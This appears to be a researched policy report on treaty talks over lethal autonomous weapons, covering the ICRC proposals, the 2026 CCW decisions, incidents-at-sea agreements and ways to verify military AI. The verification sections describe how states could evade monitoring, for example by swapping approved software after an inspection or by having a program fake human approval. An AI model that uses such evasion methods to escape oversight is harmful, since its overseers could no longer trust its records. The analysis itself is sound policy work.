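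A drone may lawfully attack an enemy soldier at one moment, but not after he is badly wounded or raises his hands, and the drone may not detect that change in time. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It also warns that police forces and armed groups could come to use weapons that make such attacks. It proposes banning any autonomous weapon that can be triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact.

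That ban has military drawbacks. It would apply even in an empty demilitarised zone, one of the places where Ronald Arkin thinks autonomous weapons could be justified. An army facing infantry attacks would also give up a weapon that its enemy might keep.

For other targets, the ICRC wants to allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude, for example, a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day. A commander could lawfully attack the bus while the soldiers were on board, but a drone trained to recognise it might strike after it had returned to its normal route and was carrying children again. Under this rule, the truck-hunting drone could still attack army trucks but not civilian vans, even those the enemy was using. Both armies in Ukraine depend on civilian vehicles, so either could protect its supplies from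 autonomous drones by moving them in civilian vans, although piloted drones could still attack them.

The rule would also simplify the legal question about the Zaporizhzhia attack. Under existing law, Russia could argue that the gas station supplied the Ukrainian army. A propane tank is not military by nature, so a drone programmed to look for one would break the new rule even if the station did supply the army.

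### How a limit of testing becomes a legal limit

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, spent three years drafting possible rules. Its *Rolling text* (2025) would prohibit using these weapons if "their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires in the circumstances.

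Suppose testers have tried the drone only in open country and a commander wants to send it into a town. Under the American safety standard, the missing trials are a source of risk, and an official of suitable rank may accept that risk. Under the draft rule, a commander who cannot anticipate what the drone will do in the town may not use it there, and no official could waive the restriction.

The limits on time, area and number of attacks make this easier to satisfy. Suppose the drone has passed 300 independent trials with civilian vans, so the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate of wrongful attacks is 1 per cent. On a short flight over a quiet road it might meet five vans. If its true rate is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent. If a group of these drones patrols a busy road all day and meets 500 vans, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more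 than 99 per cent. The same test results therefore support the short flight but not the all-day patrol. Allowing each drone a single attack also limits the damage from a shared fault, since ten drones can then make at most ten wrongful attacks.

The draft rule concerns a weapon's effects, so the commander does not need to understand the weapon's neural network. For example, a commander may be able to anticipate the effects of a poorly understood drone if it can fly only over a stretch of sea that patrols have found empty of civilian ships and it shuts down after an hour.

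The draft is less clear about how much evidence would be enough, because it sets no acceptable failure rate or minimum number of trials. It also does not specify how to treat enemy deception. If every possible deception counted as making a weapon's effects unpredictable, the rule would ban almost all weapons that use machine learning, but if deception were ignored, a state could approve the drone after testing it only against undisguised trucks.

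The experts had trouble agreeing on the testing provisions. The December 2025 draft said that states "should" test their weapons, including with realistic simulations. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, reported that some participants complained in January 2026 that earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. According to the ICRC, the July draft restored such language and called for tests in realistic and variable conditions. But after the experts finished, France listed the technical characteristics of tests as unsettled, along with legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission.

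### What did the Geneva conference decide?

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings since 2024. The United States praised them for agreeing on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

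Support for negotiations had grown. In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to begin negotiations. The five were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

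The CCW's Review Conference then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what the experts should do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a treaty quickly. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the committee on the subject, proposed a slower timetable. The United States had said in September that the work would almost certainly take several years, and according to Løvold, it preferred voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

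| Plan | Time for the work | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-state group | 25 days in 2027 | Draft of a binding protocol in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | Draft protocol by 2028 |
| United States | Several years, with more sessions each year | Voluntary guidelines |
| Decision of 21 November | Two years, 2027 and 2028 | An international instrument, with its legal form undecided |

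Talks that ended on 21 November gave the GGE a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". According to JURIST, a legal news service, the group will draft the substance and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. States have therefore not yet agreed to be bound by the rules it drafts.

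Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that each state should decide how people control its weapons. At the conference, its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

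The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted supporters of a treaty during the conference and published the total as *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously as states that support negotiating such an instrument or are open to it. The larger figure, 163, comes from a vote for negotiations on "an instrument", which might not be binding.

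Neither majority could decide the matter, because the CCW works by consensus and any one of its 128 parties can block a decision that the other 127 support. It last adopted a new protocol in 2003. The advantage of consensus is that any new protocol will have the consent of the countries with the most advanced weapons. In 1995 the CCW banned blinding laser weapons before they came into wide use, and the United States, Russia and China all later joined the ban. That was an easier case, since armies had little need for such lasers and the weapons could be defined precisely.

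Supporters could write a treaty outside the CCW, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Five European neighbours of Russia have since withdrawn from the mine ban because they feared an attack, so even a widely supported treaty can lose members where the danger is greatest. South Africa wants negotiations on binding rules, but warned in September against moving the talks out of the CCW. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had also mentioned that route.

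### What do the non-binding agreements say about testing?

Governments have made faster progress on non-binding commitments. The United States launched the most detailed one on testing, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in February 2023 and revised it that November. The declaration calls for rigorous testing within a system's well-defined uses and throughout its life. It also says states should monitor whether critical safety features have degraded in systems that keep learning, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

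These commitments could help a country that has no policy of its own, but they add little to what the Pentagon's rules already required of the United States. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but Russia and China had not. The declaration does not specify how many trials are enough, and each state judges its own results.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, also produced general commitments. In The Hague in 2023, the United States and China supported a call to action. In Seoul in 2024, 61 countries endorsed a longer text, but China did not. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a set of 20 principles, which included robust testing and clear chains of command. Neither the United States nor China signed. The countries with the largest AI programmes dropped out as the commitments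 became more specific, although worsening relations between governments may explain this equally well.

UN General Assembly resolutions reach more countries but contain less detail. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The United States and Israel have since joined the open opposition, although the 2026 text was more demanding. In 2024 the Assembly also passed a separate resolution on military AI in general. These resolutions can show where most governments stand and keep the subject on the agenda, but they set no standard for tests.

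In Peru in November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is the narrowest of the agreements. It does not mention testing and, like other nuclear pledges, covers only the final decision. The first version of the Political Declaration went further. It asked for human control of every action critical to "informing" a nuclear decision, which could include a language model's assessment, but the revised version dropped that passage.

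| Text | Testing | Software that recommends targets |
|---|---|---|
| CCW draft of December 2025 | States "should" test, including with realistic simulations | Included only as part of an autonomous weapon |
| Political Declaration | Rigorous tests within defined uses, and monitoring of systems that keep learning | Included |
| 2026 summit principles | Robust testing, in general terms | Included in military AI generally |
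| General Assembly resolutions | No test standard | Included only in those on military AI generally |
| US-China statement | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### Is existing law enough?

Russia and some other states argue that the law of armed conflict already covers every weapon, including those that use AI. It prohibits attacks on civilians and weapons that cannot be aimed at a military target. If a commander sends an unreliable drone into a crowded market, a prosecutor can call the attack indiscriminate without a treaty on AI. New rules could also be premature, because a definition written around today's drones may fit badly in ten years, and a ban might rule out a weapon that would have killed fewer civilians than artillery. India likewise warned in September against stigmatising new technology.

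The reply is that existing law mostly specifies what a commander must achieve and leaves open what evidence he needs beforehand. Two honest lawyers could study the drone's 300 trials and disagree about whether it is fit for use in a town. JURIST reports that most governments at the conference believed the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

Opponents of a treaty have themselves described some of the uncertainty. The United States said in September that the experts needed more time to explain how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a state should review a weapon it has modified, which matters a great deal for software that changes every three months. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey accepted the experts' text on the understanding that even provisions with the word "must" created no new duties and applied to each state only as far as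 its existing obligations did. Turkey, like the United States, is not a party to the treaty that requires legal reviews of new weapons. The same provision in the experts' text could therefore make a review compulsory for Britain but require something weaker of Turkey.

The United States would address this uncertainty by explaining the existing rules in more detail and having states voluntarily share their national practices. This could work among allies that trust one another's legal judgment, and it might produce useful guidance on software updates sooner than a treaty would. But it would not stop a state from interpreting the rules loosely.

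The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons is a precedent for adding a specific rule to a general one. Existing law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but governments disagreed about whether blinding a soldier was worse than killing him. With the protocol in place, they no longer had to settle that question. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would likewise remove the need to settle how well a drone recognises surrender.

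Some advocates also point to public opinion, which matters to those who rely on the "dictates of public conscience". Løvold cites a 2026 survey in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, was behind the survey. It is also easier to agree that states should control a weapon than to choose which uses to give up.

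A new treaty would add least where a government is willing to break existing rules. If Russia deliberately attacked civilians in Zaporizhzhia, the law already forbade it. A treaty would add more for careful governments that disagree about which uses a limited set of tests can justify.

### Why advice on targets mostly escapes the proposals

The experts' report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Their chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained on 4 September that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. If an operator chooses a class of targets, such as military trucks, and a drone picks the individual trucks, the drone is an autonomous weapon. The case is different if the attackers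 have identified a particular formation themselves. This is clearer than the HALO Act, whose wording might let the Pentagon treat "military trucks" as a target that a person has already selected.

A system like Maven falls outside the description when an officer approves each attack, because a person intervenes. The boundary is less clear when software passes its results straight to a weapon. The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, while the adopted wording requires only that components operate together. A program that analyses images for an autonomous drone might therefore count as part of the weapon, and some states might then have to conduct a legal review of it. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed.

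A future treaty could thus cover a program when it sends a building's location to a drone, but not when it shows that location to an officer who has 20 seconds to approve an attack. Under the December draft, states should reduce automation bias, but this provision covers only autonomous weapons, where nobody has to approve each target, although the bias is at least as serious for officers who do.

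The scope of a treaty on advisory software would be as hard to limit as that of a broader version of Directive 3000.09. Governments that already disagree about drones would be unlikely to let foreign diplomats set rules for their intelligence staff. The Political Declaration and the summit texts cover advisory software, but their commitments are voluntary.

The law of armed conflict still applies to people who use military AI. Before they attack, they must do everything feasible to check that a target is not civilian. After the strike on the school at Minab, the hard question is what counts as feasible when a headquarters produces 1,000 targets in a day, and none of the texts before the CCW would settle it.

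## Can states reduce these risks without a treaty, and could anyone check compliance?

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons may run until the end of 2028 without producing binding rules. Meanwhile, rival forces will keep meeting at sea, in the air and on disputed borders. States can still use confidence-building measures, which are steps short of arms control, such as hotlines or advance notice of exercises, that lower the chance of misunderstanding between them. These measures help only when both sides want to avoid a fight.

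*Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) recommends confidence-building measures as a response to the deadlock in wider talks on military AI. Governments disagree about whether these measures are enough. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) reports that Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement insist they cannot replace binding rules. Britain argued in 2023 that a treaty could not do the same job and would itself need such measures to work in practice.

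### Which measure would lower which risk?

| Measure | Risk it would lower | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test standards | Accidents with systems that armies field too early | A rival's weapons become more reliable too |
| Notice of exercises | Mistaking a mass launch of drones for an attack | The notice reveals part of a plan |
| Marking of autonomous vehicles | Mistaking a machine's action for a commander's order | A state can mark its vehicles falsely |
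| Hotlines | Retaliation for an accident | People may not answer, or may answer too late |
| No-go areas | Clashes in disputed places or near airliners | Agreeing to stay out may weaken a claim to the territory |
| Agreement on incidents between autonomous systems | Dangerous manoeuvres and growing exchanges of fire | A machine that follows the rules may be easier to destroy |

CNAS proposed shared test standards in 2021 but conceded that nobody could enforce them or check whether states complied. A standard would not by itself remove the temptation to skip tests, because a rival cannot see which tests an army has skipped. Blue could publish how it tests its border robots without publishing the results, which might make Red less afraid that Blue is skipping tests. The information might also help Red build a better robot, but Blue may still prefer that to an unreliable one that mistakes a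 farmer's tractor for a tank and starts firing.

In 1975, 35 states made a voluntary agreement in Helsinki to notify one another of major military activities, including exercises, and to invite observers. Later agreements added inspections and yearly exchanges of information. Miotto's *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* calls on states to develop similar measures for military AI. A state could announce, for example, that 500 drones will fly near a border on Tuesday. Its neighbour could check that claim with radar, but not a claim about what the drones' software will do.

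States could mark autonomous vehicles with paint, lights or radio signals. Fighter pilots already tip a wing to show an opponent the missiles underneath, which is a believable signal because the missiles are real. A light that means "autonomous" is less believable, because Red might put one on a boat that a sailor steers by radio, so that Blue's ships keep their distance. Many vehicles also switch in and out of autonomous mode during a mission. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) recommends a signal that a vehicle is out of control. This may be more useful, since the owner of such a vehicle usually wants others to keep clear. Ships already show two red lights, one above the other, when they cannot manoeuvre normally.

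The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. A hotline works only if both sides are willing to talk. In 2024 CNAS judged that China seemed to treat military contacts as a reward for good American behaviour, so a hotline with China might go unanswered in a crisis, when both sides would need it.

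### How does the Incidents at Sea Agreement work?

In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making another close pass by the American aircraft carrier *Essex*, killing the whole crew of the bomber. The two navies' ships had also been bumping into each other and staging mock attacks. The United States had already proposed talks, and naval staffs eventually negotiated an agreement in two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits this speed to practical discussions among naval officers, away from political attention. The two countries signed the agreement in May 1972.

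Under the agreement, captains must keep clear of the other side's ships and formations and use agreed signals. They may not simulate attacks or shine lights at another ship's bridge. The agreement does not limit the size or weapons of either fleet. The Federation of American Scientists explains that each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés pass on information about incidents, and delegations meet every year to discuss them.

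Two years after the U.S.-Soviet agreement took effect, incidents had fallen from 100 to 40 a year, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012). In 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War without a serious incident. This does not prove that the agreement was the cause, because relations between the two countries were also improving at the time. Zhang, in *Beyond Competition*, argues that the agreement merely changed the form of the confrontation.

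The results of specific complaints are better evidence. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, Soviet ships harassed American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. An American admiral recalls in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) that the harassment stopped after the United States protested through the agreement's channel. Earlier in 1983, the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, had said that several kinds of Soviet harassment ended after the Americans raised them at annual meetings. The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers because the Soviets had complained.

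The channel stayed open when relations were bad. In spring 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States complained of eight incidents around one of its ships, and American officials considered postponing the annual meeting. A legal adviser pointed out that the meeting was the place to seek redress, so the delegation went to Moscow (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). The U.S. Navy's *Annual INCSEA Consultations* (2021) announced another meeting in Moscow for May 2021.

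The agreement did not stop deliberate violations. In 1988 Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, apparently on purpose.

### What carries over to machines?

An agreement for autonomous systems could copy the rules on distance, the signals, the complaints channel and the annual meeting. CNAS also suggests radio frequencies on which crewed ships and uncrewed vehicles can communicate, and a rule against blinding an uncrewed vehicle's navigation sensors.

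The most useful rule for the border robots might be a delay before each reply. If both had to wait a minute, the tenfold growth that took 26 seconds in the earlier example would take about 26 minutes, giving an officer time to use the hotline. Each side could see whether the other's robot waited. A robot under real attack might not survive the minute, but an army can risk a robot more easily than a patrol of soldiers.

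Machines also make one part of the 1972 model easier: correcting behaviour after a complaint. Engineers can change the behaviour of a whole fleet of drone boats with one update, whereas a navy had to retrain many captains. But the next update might undo the change, and software changes far too often for a yearly meeting to keep up.

Other parts of the model depend on people. The 1972 agreement tells aircraft commanders to use great caution near the other side's ships. A pilot understands what that means, but engineers would have to turn it into distances, speeds and exceptions, and each side's engineers might choose different numbers. In 1972 both navies also wanted to protect their own crews, but a state may be less careful with an uncrewed vehicle. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft harassed and collided with an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. CNAS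 doubts that a confidence-building measure would have prevented this, because such a measure would not stop a state that chose to interfere.

The agreement also binds only armed forces. Pedrozo considers this a serious weakness in any agreement between the United States and China modeled on it, because Chinese civilian vessels carried out much of the harassment. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships stopped in front of the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* and forced it to make an emergency stop. Drone boats would make it easier to use civilian vessels this way, since a company can operate them for a navy.

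The United States and China signed their own maritime agreement in 1998. It provided for annual consultations but left out the signalling system that had helped American and Soviet captains understand each other, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. A later code for the navies of the western Pacific included signals, but dangerous encounters continued. Pedrozo opposed a closer copy of the 1972 agreement, partly because general rules for preventing collisions already existed, though those rules were written for ships with crews.

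A voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage took effect on 1 July 2026 (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026), but it does not cover small armed boats. *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), counts 60 programmes to develop uncrewed vessels in 17 countries, and almost half of the vessels it reviewed can carry weapons. In *Caught in the Undertow*, Baker (2025) expects states to exploit gaps in maritime law by using such vessels to harass rivals with little legal consequence. She warns that a state may misjudge how strongly its rival will respond.

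### Why was a missile easier to check than a drone?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. The Soviet Union could keep the SS-25, which had the same first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. Inspectors therefore had to make sure that a supposed SS-25 was not an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the two gave off different patterns of neutrons. Inspectors measured the neutrons with a detector, so they did not have to open the missile or learn how its warheads worked.

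Autonomy gives off no such signal. A Lawfare article points out that an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely operated one, and that autonomy may be just a setting. An inspector could establish that one of the Azov corps' drones can attack without an operator, but not which setting its crew will choose later.

Software is also easy to hide and replace. A state could cheat on a rule about software by showing inspectors an approved program and installing a different one an hour after they left. Cheating on the missile treaty required building, moving and storing large objects that satellites might see.

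Even with a complete copy of a model, inspectors could disagree about whether it would escalate a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz explain that researchers cannot yet analyse a neural network's internal workings well enough to produce conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

According to CNAS, outsiders can usually observe an uncrewed vehicle's position, speed, markings and radio broadcasts, and sometimes its weapons. They cannot easily tell whether a person is controlling it, how it will respond to an attack, who owns it or how many others are nearby.

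### Inspecting the hardware

*AI Verification*, by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, proposes checking whether a weapon contains AI chips and which parts those chips control. If the chip that handles navigation has no connection to the trigger, the AI cannot fire the weapon.

The physical examination is clearly possible. Ukrainian experts did something similar with the Molniya drones and ruled out radio control because the antennas were missing. A drone with both a chip and an antenna may or may not be under human control. If the drone uses one chip for navigation, tracking and release, inspectors could not tell from the wiring whether a human is in control.

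The inspected state would have to reveal the drone's wiring and components, which a rival could use to plan jamming or hacking. The state could also change the drone after the inspection. CSET therefore suggests protecting the approved software against tampering and attaching a monitor that records the faint radio emissions of the drone's electronics. Engineers have known since the 1980s that such emissions can reveal what a device is processing. However, an army would have to accept its rival's monitor on its weapons.

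### Sealed records of human approvals

In 2013 two members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scientists that campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, proposed keeping secure records of who approved each attack. The records would tie each use of force to a particular weapon and time (ICRAC, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*), and an international body would check them (Gubrud and Altmann 2013, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*).

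The main tool is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone changes a single character of the file, the code changes completely, and nobody can practically make a different file with the same code. The system could work like this:

1. Blue's control station records the video that the operator saw, the order to attack and the time.
2. It immediately sends the hash of that record to the international body, but keeps the record itself secret.
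3. If Red later claims that a drone attacked a bridge without human approval, Blue hands over the record of that one attack.
4. The body calculates the hash again. If it matches, Blue cannot have rewritten the record after the complaint.

Blue would reveal the video of a disputed attack, which might show how good its cameras are, but it would not reveal its other attacks or its software. Hashes are widely used, but rival armies are not known to have exchanged hashes of their records of attacks.

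A matching hash proves that a record has not changed since it was hashed, but the record could have been false from the start. Blue could have a program press the approval button, or use an undeclared drone that keeps no records. Even so, Altmann (2024) argues in *Verification Is Possible* that secure records can help to prove human control. An accurate record shows only that an operator approved the attack and how long they spent on it. If they spent only 20 seconds, that could be as useful for the army's own investigators to know as for its rivals.

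### Proof of which model is running

A hash can also identify an AI model. Blue registers the hash of its approved model with the inspectors. Later, an inspector sends the drone a random number. A secure chip in the drone calculates the hash of the model in the drone's memory, combines that hash with the random number and signs the result with a secret key. The random number stops Blue from replaying an old answer. Phones and cloud servers already perform similar checks.

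The model stays secret, which makes this attractive to a state that fears spying. But Red would have to trust the chip, even if Blue or one of Blue's allies had made it. The inspectors would also need to know that the drone had no second computer with another model. Blue would have to register every update.

The proof would show that the drone runs the registered version, but not whether that version can tell a van from a truck. Inspectors would have to test it to find out, and Red might use its access to develop better camouflage. The researchers who beat KataGo needed only an unchanging copy to play against.

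Much recent research on checking compliance concerns large AI systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on 18 interviews with experts and describes six layers of checks, because any single method may have a weak point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates how feasible various methods are and describes research on them as still young. Help Net Security suggests starting with the computing power each country uses for military AI, which inspectors could track as they do nuclear material. That might work for a language model that needs a large data centre, but it would not work for the recognition software in a cheap drone.

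### Watching conduct instead of code

States can avoid much of the difficulty of checking compliance by agreeing on behaviour that the other side can see. If the rule is that drone boats stay 500 metres from foreign warships, a warship can check compliance with its own radar. CNAS considers this a main advantage of an agreement on incidents. The US and Soviet (later Russian) navies have done much the same since 1972, and neither has to reveal anything that its ships do not already show at sea.

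Frequent breaches are easy to catch. An observer who notices only 5 per cent of breaches still has about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of noticing at least one of 50 independent breaches. A single breach at the start of a war is much harder to catch in time. Red could set its boats to keep their distance for ten years and then change the settings overnight.

Observing an uncrewed vehicle can also become a provocation. CNAS notes that a rival may force the vehicle to react in order to learn how its owner has programmed it. A rule on conduct should therefore also limit how closely an observer may approach.

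### Are promises worthless if nobody can check them?

Governments have good reason to distrust such promises, because a state that secretly breaks a limit may gain an advantage over one that keeps it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Help Net Security concludes that any agreement on military AI can last only if checks on compliance work.

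Governments often agree to limit weapons without oversight. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University, studied 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found no oversight for 40 per cent of the weapons they regulated. This figure doesn't measure how often governments complied with the limits.

Some limits have lasted without inspectors. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both had large stocks of poison gas, which a 1925 treaty forbade them to use. Neither used it against the other, mainly because each expected retaliation. India and China agreed in 1996 and 2005 to limit the use of firearms near their disputed border. When their soldiers fought there in 2020, they mostly used fists and clubs. Soldiers still died, but CNAS thinks the agreements probably reduced the number of deaths. In both cases, neither side could check in advance what the other would do, but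 each would have known at once if the other had broken the rule.

Rules about submarines failed under different conditions. The old law of naval warfare required attackers to provide for the safety of a merchant ship's crew, but a submarine that surfaced to do so was easy to sink. In the First World War, the advantage of ignoring the rule was too great, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

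These cases suggest that states are more likely to keep a promise about military AI if breaking it brings little advantage or if the other side would quickly notice. Keeping a safe distance at sea meets both conditions in peacetime. Human control of nuclear launches partly meets the first, because a government that wants that control for its own reasons loses little if a rival cheats. A promise that drones will never attack without human approval meets neither. When an enemy jams the radio link, a drone that waits for approval is useless, while one that attacks by itself may win the battle. Its owner can then claim that an operator gave the order. Sealed records would make that harder to claim falsely, but only if the state had agreed before the war to keep them.
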